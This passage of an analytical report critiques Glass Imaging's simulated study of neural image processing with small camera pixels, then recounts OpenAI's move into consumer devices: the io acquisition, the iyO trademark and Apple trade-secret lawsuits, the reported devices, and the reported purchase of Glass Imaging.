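| 0.65 µm | 3.07 | 177 / 162 | 527 / 547 | 592 | 0.345 / 0.223 |
| 0.55 µm | 2.60 | 191 / 175 | 552 / 633 | 699 | 0.347 / 0.204 |
| 0.45 µm | 2.13 | 210 / 196 | 553 / 669 | 854 | 0.349 / 0.183 |
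| 0.35 µm | 1.66 | 244 / 248 | 603 / 745 | 1,095 | 0.321 / 0.151 |

MTF50 and the diffraction limit are in cycles per millimetre. The neural ISP had two and a half to three and a half times the MTF50 of the conventional one at every pitch. Even with the largest pixels, it scored better on both measures than the conventional ISP did with the smallest. On a chart of Latin and East Asian text, the conventional output was practically unreadable at every pitch, while the neural output was always legible and got sharper as the pixels shrank.

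Rao told PetaPixel that the neural ISP's resolution rose by over 50 percent from the largest pixels to the smallest, while a conventional ISP "largely stalled". The paper's MTF50 figures do not support this contrast. Vertically, both rose 56 percent, the conventional ISP from 159 to 248 and the neural ISP from 477 to 745. Horizontally, the conventional ISP gained 50 percent and the neural ISP 25 percent. The neural ISP's horizontal figure barely changed between 0.55 and 0.45 µm. The paper does not give these percentages, but they can be calculated from its results.

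The company can point instead to the absolute gap, which widened from 318 to 497 cycles per millimetre vertically and from 319 to 358 horizontally. Li and colleagues specify that the absolute advantage grows, but the ratio was 3.0 vertically at both ends of the range and fell from 3.0 to 2.5 horizontally.

"Stalled" describes the LPIPS scores better. The conventional ISP's score stayed almost flat from 0.65 to 0.45 µm and improved by 10 percent over the whole range, against 38 percent for the neural ISP. But these scores are hard to compare between pitches, because the researchers scored each camera against a reference picture with that camera's own number of pixels. A scene changes less from one pixel to the next on a finer grid, which may make small patches easier to match. Comparisons between the two ISPs at the same pitch don't have this problem.

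The results show the physics wall, but in a milder form than the name suggests, because the conventional ISP's output still improved with the wider lens. A flawless lens with no processing would have an MTF50 of about 207 cycles per millimetre at F/3.55 and 442 at F/1.66, an increase of 114 percent. The conventional ISP's output gained about half that, and aberration and simple processing account for the shortfall.

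Smaller pixels also brought diminishing returns for the neural ISP. The product of its horizontal and vertical figures, a rough measure of detail per unit of sensor area, nearly doubled as pixels shrank from 0.75 to 0.35 µm, while the number of pixels rose 4.6 times. On a sensor the size of the Honor Magic8 Pro's, the smallest pixels would produce a picture of about 510 megapixels. The published network would need at least nine seconds to process the whole picture on a 100-TOPS chip, though a phone could still process a small crop quickly.

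### Half contrast near the diffraction limit

With the largest pixels, the neural ISP kept half the contrast in stripes of about 480 cycles per millimetre. That is below the lens's limit of 512 for green light, and none of the other neural results exceeds the limit for its lens. But at 480 cycles, even a flawless F/3.55 lens passes only 1.9 percent of the contrast in green light, so the network must have amplified the remaining contrast about 27 times. The true factor was higher because of the lens's aberrations.

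Ordinary deconvolution would amplify the noise by the same factor, from 1.8 percent of the signal to about 48 percent. A network can avoid this on a test pattern because the same stripes repeat across the whole area it looks at, so it can in effect average thousands of noisy readings. With 150 by 150 pixels, the uncertainty in the pattern's strength falls to about 0.02 percent, and a ripple of 1.9 percent stands out. A small printed letter covers far fewer pixels. With 10 by 10 pixels, the uncertainty is about 0.25 percent, still low enough to detect the ripple in bright light. In the study's dim light, where the noise is ten times as strong, the uncertainty would be 2.5 percent, which is larger than the ripple.

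Colour gives even clearer evidence of learned expectations. In red light at 0.65 µm, the F/3.55 lens transmits no detail finer than 433 cycles per millimetre. If the finished stripes are grey at 480 cycles per millimetre, the network must have reconstructed most of the red part from green and blue. It has presumably learned that fine detail usually has the same shape in all three colours. This sensible assumption is correct for a grey test pattern but would not help with fine red stripes on black.

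MTF is also an awkward measure for any such network. It assumes a linear system, in which doubling the contrast of the stripes doubles the contrast of the result and one test pattern predicts the response to all others. Fry, Triantaphillidou and colleagues (2019), in *Validation of Modulation Transfer Functions and Noise Power Spectra from Natural Scenes*, explain why this assumption fails when software adapts to the content of a picture. Noise filters and sharpening treat edges, stripes and natural textures differently, so each test chart gives a different MTF. Li and colleagues used smooth stripes, one of the better traditional patterns. Such stripes are not much like real scenes, but they trigger less sharpening than the edges in other charts, and according to Fry and colleagues they describe the finest detail a nonlinear system can resolve quite well.

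The half-contrast threshold also favours the neural ISP, because its contrast falls more steeply near the highest frequencies than that of the simply demosaiced picture. The researchers say the neural ISP trades some of the finest detail for strong contrast in slightly coarser detail, and that most viewers would prefer this trade, which also suppresses moiré. A threshold of 5 or 10 percent would probably show a smaller advantage.

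A dead leaves chart would be a harder test. It consists of overlapping discs of random size and brightness, which imitate the textures and hidden edges of natural scenes and give a network no regular pattern to continue. *Hybrid Training of Denoising Networks to Improve the Texture Acutance* (2024) uses such a chart with a calculation that compares the finished picture directly with the known target:

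MTF = shared power of target and picture ÷ power of target

False texture from a network has no consistent relation to the target, so on average it adds nothing to the shared power. The shared power is easy to calculate in a simulation because the target is known exactly. Repeating the stripe test at low contrast would also help, because a linear system would give the same curve for stripes of 10 percent contrast as for strong ones, while a network biased toward bold stripes would not.

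### Ten frames in dim light

Small pixels have a reputation for poor pictures in the dark, so Li and colleagues repeated the test at a signal-to-noise ratio of 15 decibels, roughly that of a picture taken in a dark room or at twilight. At that level the noise is 18 percent of the signal, as it would be if each pixel collected only about 32 electrons. They tested only the hardest camera, with 0.35 µm pixels and the F/1.66 lens, using a single frame and a burst of ten.

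| Method | MTF50, horizontal / vertical | LPIPS |
|---|---|---|
| Conventional ISP, one frame | 206 / 199 | 0.482 |
| Conventional ISP, ten frames | 193 / 198 | 0.414 |
| Neural ISP, one frame | 509 / 655 | 0.225 |
| Neural ISP, ten frames | 621 / 688 | 0.171 |
| Burstormer, original weights | 222 / 238 | 0.645 |
| Burstormer, trained adapter | 275 / 285 | 0.368 |
| BurstM, original weights | 217 / 245 | 0.437 |
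| BurstM, trained adapter | 241 / 254 | 0.374 |

With ten frames, the neural ISP nearly matched its single-frame results in bright light, and slightly exceeded them in the horizontal direction. The conventional ISP's MTF50 didn't improve. The researchers call this a "striking asymmetry" and conclude that blur, not noise, limits the conventional ISP.

The researchers are probably right about blur, but MTF50 would have shown this result in almost any case, because it measures how much contrast survives, and averaging frames reduces noise without changing the blur. The extra frames did make the conventional pictures less noisy. LPIPS scores improved by 14 percent for the conventional pictures and 24 percent for the neural ISP, a much smaller difference than on MTF50.

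The single-frame results also suggest that the stripe patterns make the network look better than it is. Noise was ten times as strong in dim light as in bright light, yet the neural ISP's MTF50 fell by only 16 percent horizontally and 12 percent vertically. On photographs, its LPIPS score worsened by about half, from 0.151 to 0.225. The two scales are not directly comparable, but the difference would be expected if the network can recover a long, regular pattern from heavy noise but often misses fine detail such as an eyelash.

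Burstormer and BurstM, the two published burst networks in the table, performed much worse. Both were built for ordinary Bayer sensors, so the researchers first converted the Hex Bayer data into a form each could use. They then replaced the fixed conversion with a small trainable adapter, while keeping the original network's weights frozen. The adapters helped considerably, especially for Burstormer, but both networks still performed far worse than GlassAI's.

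Li and colleagues conclude that training for a specific camera matters more than the size of the network. BurstM has three times as many parameters as theirs, so size alone doesn't explain the result. But the frozen networks were not fully trained for this lens. A small adapter in front can rearrange colours but can't do much about blur that the rest of the network has never learned to correct. Training Burstormer fully on the same pairs would show whether Glass Imaging has a better network or only better training data. The large gain from the adapter suggests that full training would close more of the gap.

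### Smaller pixels behind the same lens

In an appendix, the researchers kept the lens at F/2.6 and changed only the pixel size, which is closer to the choice a phone maker faces when a supplier offers a denser sensor for an existing camera. The neural ISP's LPIPS score improved from 0.249 at 0.75 µm to 0.168 at 0.35 µm, nearly as much as when the lens widened too. The conventional ISP gained almost nothing over the same range. Its score improved from 0.380 to 0.347 at 0.55 µm, then slipped back to 0.374.

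Judging by these scores, the neural ISP can make use of smaller pixels without a wider lens. The paper gives no MTF50 for this test, although MTF50 would have separated the pixels' contribution from the lens's. However small the pixels were, the neural ISP could not match at F/2.6 the 745 cycles per millimetre it reached at F/1.66, because that figure is above the diffraction limit of an F/2.6 lens.

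It's also unclear how the researchers handled noise. They write that noise gets worse as the pixels in this test shrink, because the same light is spread over more of them, and that a real camera would lose about 6.6 decibels between the largest and smallest pixels. But they label the results 35 decibels at every pitch. If the noise stayed constant, the test made small pixels look better than they would in a real camera.

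Both experiments include the 0.55 µm camera with the same F/2.6 lens, so comparing its two results gives a rough idea of how much the scores vary by chance. The neural ISP scored 0.204 in one and 0.202 in the other, a gap far smaller than the main differences in the study.

### How well the results apply to real phones

Li and colleagues simulated everything in the study, with good reason. Nobody can buy five telephoto modules that differ only in pixel pitch and aperture, and a simulation provides a perfect picture to compare the results with. But the simulation also meant that the network trained on exactly the blur and noise it later had to remove, whereas a real camera never matches its measurements so closely.

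The simulation leaves out diffraction at the individual pixel and light that leaks from one pixel into the next, both of which get worse as pixels shrink. It also assumes that small pixels convert light into electrons as efficiently as large ones. The sensor maker OMNIVISION (2022) reported that its 0.56 µm pixels, which are narrower than the wavelength of red light, still converted light very efficiently, but a 0.35 µm pixel is narrower than the wavelength of almost all visible light.

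Very small pixels could also hold too few electrons. A pixel must collect about 3,200 electrons to reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 35 decibels. If a 0.75 µm pixel holds 4,500 and capacity shrinks in proportion to area, a 0.35 µm pixel holds about 1,000 and can reach at most 30 decibels in one frame. A phone could reach 35 decibels by merging three or four frames.

The conventional ISP is a weak baseline. It uses bilinear interpolation, which ignores edges, unlike the demosaicing in ordinary phones. This is a particular handicap with a Hex Bayer pattern. Some sensors now use learned methods. Sony's 200-megapixel Lytia 901 has an on-chip circuit for AI-based remosaicing, which Sony says improves fine patterns and lettering, according to PetaPixel's *Sony’s New 200MP Sensor Promises Nearly 17 Stops of Dynamic Range* (2025). Li and colleagues describe their baseline as representative of conventional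 hardware without learned or lens-aware processing. That definition is fair, but the best phones don't use this kind of processing.

An independent comparison with a real phone found a smaller difference. *Computational Optics for Mobile Terminals in Mass Production* (Chen, Lin and colleagues, 2023) compared photographs from an Honor 20 Pro, corrected by a lens-aware network, with the phone's own pictures. In the centre, the phone's stronger sharpening produced similar results. The network was clearly better towards the edges, where the phone had smoothed away leaves and thin cords. The phone's lens and sensor differ from a modern telephoto's, so the comparison provides little evidence about 0.35 µm pixels. It suggests, though, that a threefold advantage over a simple baseline will shrink against a well-tuned phone.

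The study also omits an obvious middle option, a conventional ISP with a deconvolution step for the known lens. The researchers had the exact PSF of every simulated camera, so they could have included one. Without it, the results show that correcting the lens is very valuable, but not how much of the benefit requires a neural network. The noise calculations above suggest that a network would do considerably better near the diffraction limit, though the difference might be modest for coarser detail.

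For a product, the most serious omission is probably variation between phones. Chen and colleagues also tested several units of the Honor 20 Pro. They found that networks with fixed weights could not fit the differences between units well, especially towards the edges of the picture, so they designed a network that adjusts its weights to each image. On simulated pictures from one unit, the best competing network scored slightly higher than theirs. Across several units, the competitor's score fell by 2.7 decibels and theirs by 2.0, which put theirs ahead. But they noted that many phones run such adaptive operations inefficiently. Glass Imaging's published network relies mostly on plain convolutions, which are less adaptable.

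The seven authors, all from Glass Imaging, chose the baseline, the tests and how to treat rival networks, and most of those choices helped their product. But they published enough figures for readers to check the claims, including figures that cast doubt on the word "stalled".

The simulation uses the same lens design at every aperture, whereas a real designer would rework the lens for F/1.66 to reduce aberration. Li and colleagues therefore call their test "somewhat pessimistic" for small pixels. They add that a better lens would also narrow the absolute gap between the two ISPs, because the conventional ISP would leave less blur uncorrected.

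### The case for simpler lenses

The paper's most useful idea for phone makers is that "the lens does not need to be perfect". Attar has made the same argument for cheaper and thinner lenses. Li and colleagues extend it to lenses with wider openings, which would then not need a more complicated design.

Other researchers have found some support for this. *Revealing the preference for correcting separated aberrations in joint optic-image design* (2023) describes a phone lens that its designers made 10 percent shorter. In fine detail, the shorter lens passed less than half the contrast of the original, but the results were comparable after correction by a matching network. The designers concentrated on reducing three types of aberration (coma, astigmatism and field curvature) and left the rest to the software. They also trained the network on lenses with simulated assembly errors, which made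 it much more tolerant of tilted or off-centre elements, though the results were somewhat less sharp than with a perfectly assembled lens.

Aggarwal's slides include Glass Imaging's own example of poor optics, showing pictures from the Xiaomi Mix 4's selfie camera before and after GlassAI. That camera sits behind the phone's screen, so light must pass through the display to reach it. Lens design cannot remove that problem, so software is the natural place to deal with it. The company selected these pictures itself.

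Even with a simpler lens, the study's best camera probably would not fit in a phone. Li and colleagues write that their designs stay physically plausible because the focal length doesn't change. But a telephoto like the Honor Magic8 Pro's has a real focal length of about 22 mm, so its opening is roughly 8.5 mm wide at F/2.6 and would be more than 13 mm wide at F/1.66, which is more than the thickness of most phones. A manufacturer could bring the opening back to about 8.5 mm by using a smaller sensor with a shorter lens, but would then lose the extra pixels. Another option is an anamorphic lens like Glass Imaging's.

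Recent phones have lenses with much smaller apertures than F/1.66. The Xiaomi 18 Pro, which launched in September 2026, has a 200-megapixel telephoto camera with an F/2.4 lens and a 1/1.56-inch sensor, according to Mehta (2026), in *This dual 200MP flagship is telling Samsung how to build*. The Oppo Find X9 Pro's telephoto sensor has the same size and pixel count, with 0.5 µm pixels.

Vivo may instead be moving toward larger pixels. Simons (2026), in *This Ultra phone could destroy Samsung and Google*, reports a leak that the company is testing a 1/1.12-inch, 200-megapixel telephoto sensor for its X500 Ultra, up from 1/1.4 inches in earlier models. With the same number of pixels, each would be about 0.7 µm wide instead of 0.56. The camera would rely less on software, but its lens would need to be about a quarter longer to give the same view.

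## OpenAI's move into consumer devices, May 2025 to September 2026

OpenAI sold no hardware when Glass Imaging began licensing GlassAI. People used ChatGPT on a website, or in apps on phones and computers that other companies had designed. On 21 May 2025, OpenAI announced that it would buy io, a device company about a year old that had no products on sale, for about $6.5 billion in stock. OpenAI's hardware plans, and most of its legal trouble over them, came from that purchase.

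### The io deal

Jony Ive, io's best-known founder, had led design at Apple during the iPhone years. *A letter from Sam & Jony* (Altman and Ive, 2025) dates the collaboration to 2023, when Ive's design firm LoveFrom began working quietly with OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. A year later Ive founded io with Scott Cannon, Evans Hankey and Tang Tan. Hankey and Tan had also held senior posts at Apple, Hankey in industrial design and Tan in product design for the iPhone and Apple Watch.

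OpenAI had acquired 23 percent of io in late 2024, so it only had to pay for the other 77 percent, about $5 billion. It paid in its own shares, which valued OpenAI at $300 billion, and 55 io staff moved over, according to *Sam & Jony introduce io* (2025), a thread on OpenAI's user forum that cites Reuters. The price for all of io was nearly $120 million per person. io had no sales, so OpenAI was paying for a team, some designs and access to Ive.

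OpenAI's shares rose in value. Investors valued the company at $852 billion by April 2026, according to Apple's *Complaint for Trade Secret Misappropriation and Breach of Contract* (2026), although part of the increase in valuation was new money they had invested.

LoveFrom stayed independent, and Ive did not become an OpenAI employee. When OpenAI announced on 9 July 2025 that the io team had merged into the company, it said Ive and LoveFrom had taken on "deep design and creative responsibilities across OpenAI".

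The main reason Altman and Ive gave for making devices was that computers are now "seeing, thinking and understanding", but people still use them through "traditional products and interfaces". Altman repeated this in a court declaration quoted by 9to5Mac, saying the aim was to go beyond such products. A computer needs a camera to see, though Altman and Ive did not mention one.

OpenAI also has a commercial reason to make its own device, which the letter left out. Apple decides what apps may do on an iPhone, and a ChatGPT app can't keep the camera running in the background all day. On its own device, OpenAI could decide this itself. Fortune (2026) likewise reported that OpenAI wanted more from hardware than a popular gadget. Apple's lawyers, who are not neutral, point to pressure from investors ahead of a planned stock market listing.

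### The name and the launch date

OpenAI gave up the name io less than nine months after announcing the deal. iyO, a startup that makes an earpiece for talking to AI, sued for trademark infringement in June 2025. Judge Trina Thompson temporarily barred OpenAI, io, Altman and Ive from using the name to market or sell products related to iyO's. Three judges on the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld that order on 3 December 2025 in *IYO, Inc. v. IO Products, Inc*.

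iyO argued that customers would mistake it for part of the much better-known io. This is the reverse of a typical trademark case, in which a small company trades on a famous one's name. The judges found such confusion likely enough to justify the order. The names differ by one letter and sound identical, and io had described its product as "competitive" with iyO's in correspondence. iyO's chief executive and investors also said that io's launch had put the startup's fundraising at risk.

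OpenAI replied that the case was premature because it had not released or advertised a product and would not do so for at least a year. The judges disagreed because a working prototype existed and OpenAI had made its May 2025 video specifically to build anticipation for the first device. But they read the order as covering only products similar enough to iyO's "audio computer". OpenAI could have kept the name for an unrelated device, but in February 2026 it dropped the name for all its AI hardware.

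The case also produced some of the most reliable public information about the device, because witnesses sign court declarations under penalty of perjury. In June 2025 Tan declared that the prototype Altman had praised was at least a year from going on sale. Tan added that its design was not final, "but it is not an in-ear device, nor a wearable device". Hankey declared that io had "no current plans" for a custom-moulded earpiece, according to 9to5Mac.

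These denials don't rule out earbuds as a later product. Tan's covers a single prototype, and Hankey's covers one type of earpiece at one point in time. Emails in the case showed that OpenAI and io had taken a close interest in in-ear devices.

OpenAI's public statements about timing mix up showing a device and selling it. The May 2025 video included a promise to share the team's work "next year". On 19 January 2026 Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, said the company was "on track" to unveil its first device in the second half of the year, according to Axios' *OpenAI aims to debut first device in 2026* (2026).

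*OpenAI's first hardware slips to 2027* reported that three weeks later Peter Welinder, an OpenAI vice president, told the court no device would reach customers before March 2027. TechRepublic's *OpenAI Drops 'io' Branding for Planned AI Hardware* (2026) covers the same filing. OpenAI could keep both promises by showing the device late in 2026 and selling it the following spring. But the appeal judges had understood the video to mean a release in 2026, and many customers probably had too.

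OpenAI had a reason to stress how far off the device was, because it used the later date to argue for moving a hearing on a longer-lasting ban from April 2026 to January 2027, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Asks Injunction Hearing Delay, Says It Dropped 'Io' Name* (2026). The date is still more credible than the rumours, because OpenAI had sworn to it and would have had to explain the discrepancy if it had shipped early.

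The dispute then spread beyond the name. Tan's declaration mentioned talks with an engineer who had since left iyO, and iyO sued that engineer, Dan Sargent, in July 2025, according to Fortune (2025). In an amended complaint, iyO alleged that Sargent had downloaded design files and shared them with Tan, and that Tan had looked over iyO's internal materials and product samples at a meeting in San Francisco in June 2024. iyO claimed this sped up io's work by a decade, according to *iyO amends lawsuit against OpenAI’s io, now alleges trade secret theft*. The claim is hard to believe because io still had nothing on sale two years after the alleged meeting.

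### Hiring from Apple

Tan became OpenAI's chief hardware officer and recruited heavily from Apple. Riley reported dozens of hires in the months after the io deal. According to Apple, more than 400 of its former employees worked at OpenAI by July 2026. That total covers every kind of job, so it doesn't measure the size of the device team.

On 10 July 2026 Apple sued OpenAI, io, Tan and the electrical engineer Chang Liu in federal court in California, accusing them of taking trade secrets.

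The most specific allegations concern Liu, who left Apple for OpenAI in January 2026. Apple alleges that Liu kept a work laptop and discovered that, because of a software bug, he could still access Apple's network storage. He then allegedly downloaded dozens of confidential files over several weeks while developing hardware for OpenAI, including a presentation on how Apple makes and tests circuit boards. Apple quotes a message in which Liu told a former colleague that the access was "so funny".

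Apple accuses Tan of asking job candidates who still worked at Apple to bring "actual parts" to their interviews for "show and tell". It also alleges that OpenAI or its partners got a supplier to use a secret metal-finishing technique by misleading the supplier into thinking Apple had agreed.

Stanford law professor Mark Lemley said in Reuters' *Apple sues OpenAI, two former employees for trade secrets theft* (2026) that hiring hundreds of people from a competitor is legal in California, but that it would be a problem for OpenAI if the employees had taken confidential documents and OpenAI was using them. The case therefore depends much more on the files and parts than on the number of hires.

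OpenAI first responded that it had "no interest in other companies' trade secrets", according to Fortune (2026). On 3 August it published a fuller defence, *Apple is getting this wrong* (2026), with copies of messages and emails. OpenAI wrote that Tan had always told the team not to use other companies' confidential information, and that Apple often fails to cut off departing employees' access to its systems.

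The messages help Liu somewhat. They show that an Apple employee asked for technical explanations and contacts after Liu had left, as late as March 2026, and that Liu suggested where to look. Another employee who was added to the conversation called it "highly irregular" and asked to be removed. So some Apple staff were careless too. But the published messages contain no request for Liu to download dozens of files, and they don't explain the message about network storage.

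The emails undermine both companies' accounts of what happened in February. Apple's outside lawyer emailed OpenAI's general counsel about former employees keeping confidential information. Minutes later, the lawyer sent a second email, meant for someone else, thanking him for a phone call that had never taken place. The general counsel complained to Apple's own lawyers that evening, but Apple told the court that it had raised its concerns in February and that OpenAI "never responded".

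OpenAI claims that Apple had said it was "resolving any issues". In the email, those words describe an offer of cooperation from a former Apple employee named Wang, not a notice to OpenAI that the matter was closed. The published correspondence ends with Apple's in-house lawyer confirming that the outside lawyer represented the company and inviting further questions.

The lawsuit could delay OpenAI's devices as well as cost the company money. Apple is seeking damages and both preliminary and permanent injunctions, which would order OpenAI to stop using the information, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. Apple formally requested the preliminary injunction in early August, according to Reuters' *Apple Seeks Preliminary Injunction Against OpenAI in Trade Secrets Case* (2026).

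That request and OpenAI's motion to dismiss the case were due for a hearing on 14 October, according to Bloomberg's *Apple, OpenAI Head to Court in High-Stakes AI Trade Secret Fight* (2026). The judge said he was "highly likely" to grant the injunction, according to AppleInsider's *OpenAI swears it won't use the Apple trade secrets* (2026). Levytam (2026), in *OpenAI Agrees Not to Use Allegedly Stolen Apple Trade Secrets [Report]*, reports that OpenAI then agreed not to use the disputed secrets while the case continues and to have 14 employees' devices forensically copied.

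A company without Apple's secrets would lose little by promising not to use them, so AppleInsider, a site for Apple enthusiasts, went too far in treating OpenAI's promise as a near-admission that it has them. If OpenAI's engineers did use Apple's files, though, they may have to redesign parts of the product. OpenAI has also accused one of its former employees of taking files about an unreleased AI product to Apple, and has asked for time to investigate and perhaps countersue (Law360's *OpenAI Tells Court Ex-Worker Took Confidential Files To Apple*).

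In its complaint, Apple gives examples of component technologies it considers secret. They include power management chips, batteries, displays, sound and touch, but not cameras. If the list roughly reflects the skills of the people OpenAI had hired, OpenAI lacked camera expertise that Glass Imaging could provide. This is a guess, since Apple presents the list only as examples. Attar and Bishop had left Apple by 2019, long before this hiring.

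### The reported devices

By mid-September 2026 OpenAI had put one hardware product on sale, Codex Micro, a small programmable keypad for people who use its coding agent. It reached customers in July, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI’s first Jony Ive device is a screen-free speaker*. Welinder's date of March 2027 evidently referred to the devices designed with Ive.

OpenAI has confirmed that it is developing consumer devices. According to Apple, OpenAI has also confirmed that it had finished its first prototypes by November 2025. Descriptions of particular products come from press reports, mostly by TechCrunch, The Information and Bloomberg, and these reports rely largely on unnamed sources.

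| Device | Reported in 2026 | Outlet | Camera |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earbuds | January | TechCrunch | No details |
| Speaker | February, July, August | The Information, Bloomberg | Yes |
| Lamp | February | The Information | No details |
| Glasses (under consideration) | February | The Information | No details |
| Phone built around AI agents | April | TechCrunch | No details |

The earbuds and the phone have the least support. *OpenAI купує виробника камер для смартфонів Glass Imagin* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian article on the Glass Imaging purchase, calls both rumours and links to TechCrunch's reports. On 21 January, TechCrunch wrote that OpenAI aimed to ship its first device in 2026 and that it could be earbuds. Less than three weeks later, Welinder contradicted that shipping date. OpenAI may still be developing earbuds, but Welinder can't have been referring to a product planned for sale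 in 2026.

The phone report followed on 27 April and said that AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for the user, would replace the usual apps. Сизов gives no camera details for either product. A phone would almost certainly have a camera, and it would be the easiest place to use software that Glass Imaging had developed for phones.

The speaker is much better documented. The Information described it in February, according to MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026). The speaker would have a camera, learn about its users and their surroundings, and recognise faces much as Apple's Face ID does. The report gave early 2027 as the release date, which fits Welinder's statement. It also said the device would be more active than today's smart speakers and would see, listen and respond "in more proactive ways", in the words of Ticong (2026), in *OpenAI’s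 First AI Device Could Be a Smart Speaker*.

Bloomberg added on 14 July that the speaker has no screen and that its mechanical parts move by themselves to imitate human behaviour. A rechargeable battery lets the owner carry it around the home, for example to the laundry room during chores, then to the kitchen for help with cooking. Its camera and other sensors help it interpret its surroundings, according to the Bloomberg passage quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's First Device Will Be Moveable, Screenless Speaker Built as AI Companion*.

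In August, Bloomberg reported that the speaker was shaped like a doughnut and had several cameras and microphones. Android Authority's *OpenAI's first AI smart speaker reportedly won't just talk, it'll move too* (2026) gives the price as $300 to $400, while Riley puts it at around $300. Both describe it as a plan, and the price could easily change before 2027.

The camera is among the best-supported details because two news organisations reported it five months apart, although they may have shared some sources. Only The Information reported face recognition. The speaker also fits Tan's sworn description, since it is neither in-ear nor wearable. A source told Fortune in July that the first device's design was final. If so, OpenAI had probably settled the main camera hardware before news of the Glass Imaging deal broke, though it could still change the software.

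### The investment in Opal

OpenAI invested in a camera company before it bought io. In August 2024 The Information reported that OpenAI would lead a $60 million funding round for Opal, a San Francisco webcam startup, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI reportedly leads $60M round for webcam startup Opal* (2024). Opal's main product at the time was the Tadpole, a $149 webcam about 3 cm square that clips to a laptop.

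OpenAI invested $40 million in Opal in a funding round that closed in early 2025, according to WIRED's *Flush With Cash From OpenAI, Opal Is Making an AI-Powered Audio Gadget* (2026). Other investors included Samsung and Peter Thiel. WIRED put Opal's value at around $275 million in June 2026. If the funding round set that valuation, OpenAI's $40 million would have bought about 15 percent of the company. Opal declined to comment, and OpenAI did not reply to WIRED.

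Altman had been an early customer and fan of Opal's first webcam, the C1. Opal has since renamed itself Opal Electronics and is working on an audio gadget first, so the investment is better evidence that OpenAI was interested in small teams that make well-designed hardware than that it wanted cameras.

### Doubts about the plan

Two AI gadgets had already failed when OpenAI bought io. The Humane AI Pin was a $699 badge with a camera, a microphone and a small projector, and its makers hoped it would let people leave their phones at home. Reviewers disliked it, and Humane, in which Altman had invested, stopped selling it in early 2025 after HP acquired its assets. The Rabbit R1, a $199 handheld assistant released in 2024, also had a camera. Reviewers found it unreliable and complained that it did little a phone couldn't do.

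Ive dismissed both gadgets as poor products, and Altman called OpenAI's prototype "the coolest piece of technology that the world will have ever seen". Ive may be right about the gadgets, but nobody can judge whether OpenAI's device is better until it appears.

The speaker should be easier to design and sell than Humane's pin. Humane had to fit a computer, camera and battery into something light enough to wear on a shirt, and then persuade people to use it instead of a phone. A speaker can be bigger and heavier, and it works alongside the phone. AI models have also improved a lot since 2024, which should prevent some of the wrong answers that reviewers complained about.

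The easier job, however, means competing with existing products. Amazon has sold speakers with cameras since 2017, although those have screens. People familiar with the project told Bloomberg that OpenAI saw its device as a completely new category. Some observers were sceptical that a $6.5 billion purchase had led to a portable speaker, according to Techopedia's *OpenAI’s Portable AI Speaker Could Change the Smart Home*. OpenAI would have to sell 16 to 22 million speakers at $300 to $400 each to take in $6.5 billion, before paying for parts. The speaker doesn't have to repay the whole price by itself, because OpenAI could also earn money from subscriptions and plans a family of devices.

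Manufacturing is a more immediate difficulty. OpenAI has no factories. According to Apple, OpenAI chose Foxconn, which assembles iPhones, as a manufacturing partner in 2025, and Luxshare and Goertek, two other Apple suppliers, for components. These companies know how to make millions of precise devices, but they also depend on Apple for business and have signed strict confidentiality agreements with it. Apple designs some of the machinery in its suppliers' factories and restricts its use. A supplier working for both companies has to keep Apple's methods out of OpenAI's products, and the lawsuit gives it good reason to be cautious.

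OpenAI has looked for alternatives to its Asian suppliers. In January 2026 it invited proposals from companies that manufacture in the United States, including makers of silicon and motors, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Seeks US Suppliers for Planned Robotics, AI Device Push* (2026). The request also covered robots and data centres and gave no budget or schedule, so it is unclear how much it will help with making the speaker. OpenAI is unlikely to replace the Asian suppliers before 2027.

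Another problem is the shortage of memory chips, which OpenAI has helped cause. AI data centres use so much memory that it has become scarce and expensive for other buyers. Apple's Tim Cook has called the cost "unsustainable", and Apple plans to raise its prices, according to The Verge. Apple buys parts for hundreds of millions of devices a year, so a newcomer with smaller orders will probably get worse terms.

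Higher prices at Apple and other established companies would at least make OpenAI's look less steep. A speaker would also need much less memory than a phone, because it will probably send most of its work to OpenAI's servers. Memory prices would affect the phone far more, because running AI models on the device and processing large RAW bursts both take a lot of memory.

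## The purchase reported in September 2026

The first reports of the purchase all rest on a Wall Street Journal article of 14 September that cited unnamed sources, so the number of reports adds little to the evidence. According to the Journal, OpenAI had quietly bought Glass Imaging in the preceding months. Other outlets repeated the Journal's figures, sometimes at third hand. Constantin, for example, credits the 2025 valuation of $100 million to The Information, which took it from the Journal.

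The purchase is better supported than the price, because only some of the Journal's sources gave the valuation of more than $300 million, according to Telecompaper's *OpenAI buys smartphone camera startup Glass Imaging*. Some outlets dropped the words "more than", as in Sunil's (2026) *OpenAI buys smartphone camera maker Glass Imaging for $300 million*. The Journal's figure is a minimum, so any ratio calculated from it is a minimum too.

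Neither company had confirmed the deal when Riley wrote about it that evening, and OpenAI did not immediately answer TechCrunch's request for comment. This silence is only weak evidence against the report, because Apple also said little when it bought LinX.

In mid-September, no information was available about which Glass Imaging staff would join OpenAI, or how OpenAI had split the payment between cash and shares. OpenAI had been much more open about its purchase of io, and Engadget's *OpenAI buys Jony Ive's design startup for $6.5 billion* already reported who was joining.

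Official filings are unlikely to reveal the terms soon, because neither company has publicly traded shares and so neither has to publish them. OpenAI would have to disclose far more before a stock market listing, but Calcalist reports that Altman has ruled one out for this year. Even in a listing, US rules generally require separate accounts for an acquired business only above a threshold of 20 percent of the buyer's size. The $300 million figure for Glass Imaging is about 0.04 percent of OpenAI's April 2026 valuation, so a prospectus might include the purchase only in a total for small acquisitions.

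The date of the deal is also uncertain. On 1 June PetaPixel published an article in which Attar said the company was proud to see its software in a phone on the market, and its engineers published their study of small pixels the same month. This looks like normal marketing by a company still seeking customers, which suggests the deal came in the summer. But talks could already have been under way, and a company keeping a sale secret has good reason to keep marketing as usual.

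The Korean report *오픈AI, 카메라 기술 품었다⋯자체 AI 기기 개발 박차* (정, 2026) describes the purchase as complete and presents it as a sign that OpenAI kept acquiring technology despite Apple's trade-secret lawsuit. The timing doesn't quite establish that, because OpenAI may have agreed to the deal before Apple sued, though probably after the February email from Apple's lawyer.

### The price in proportion

The $300 million price is three times Glass Imaging's 2025 valuation, set at most 16 months earlier, and nearly ten times the $31.5 million the company had raised in total.

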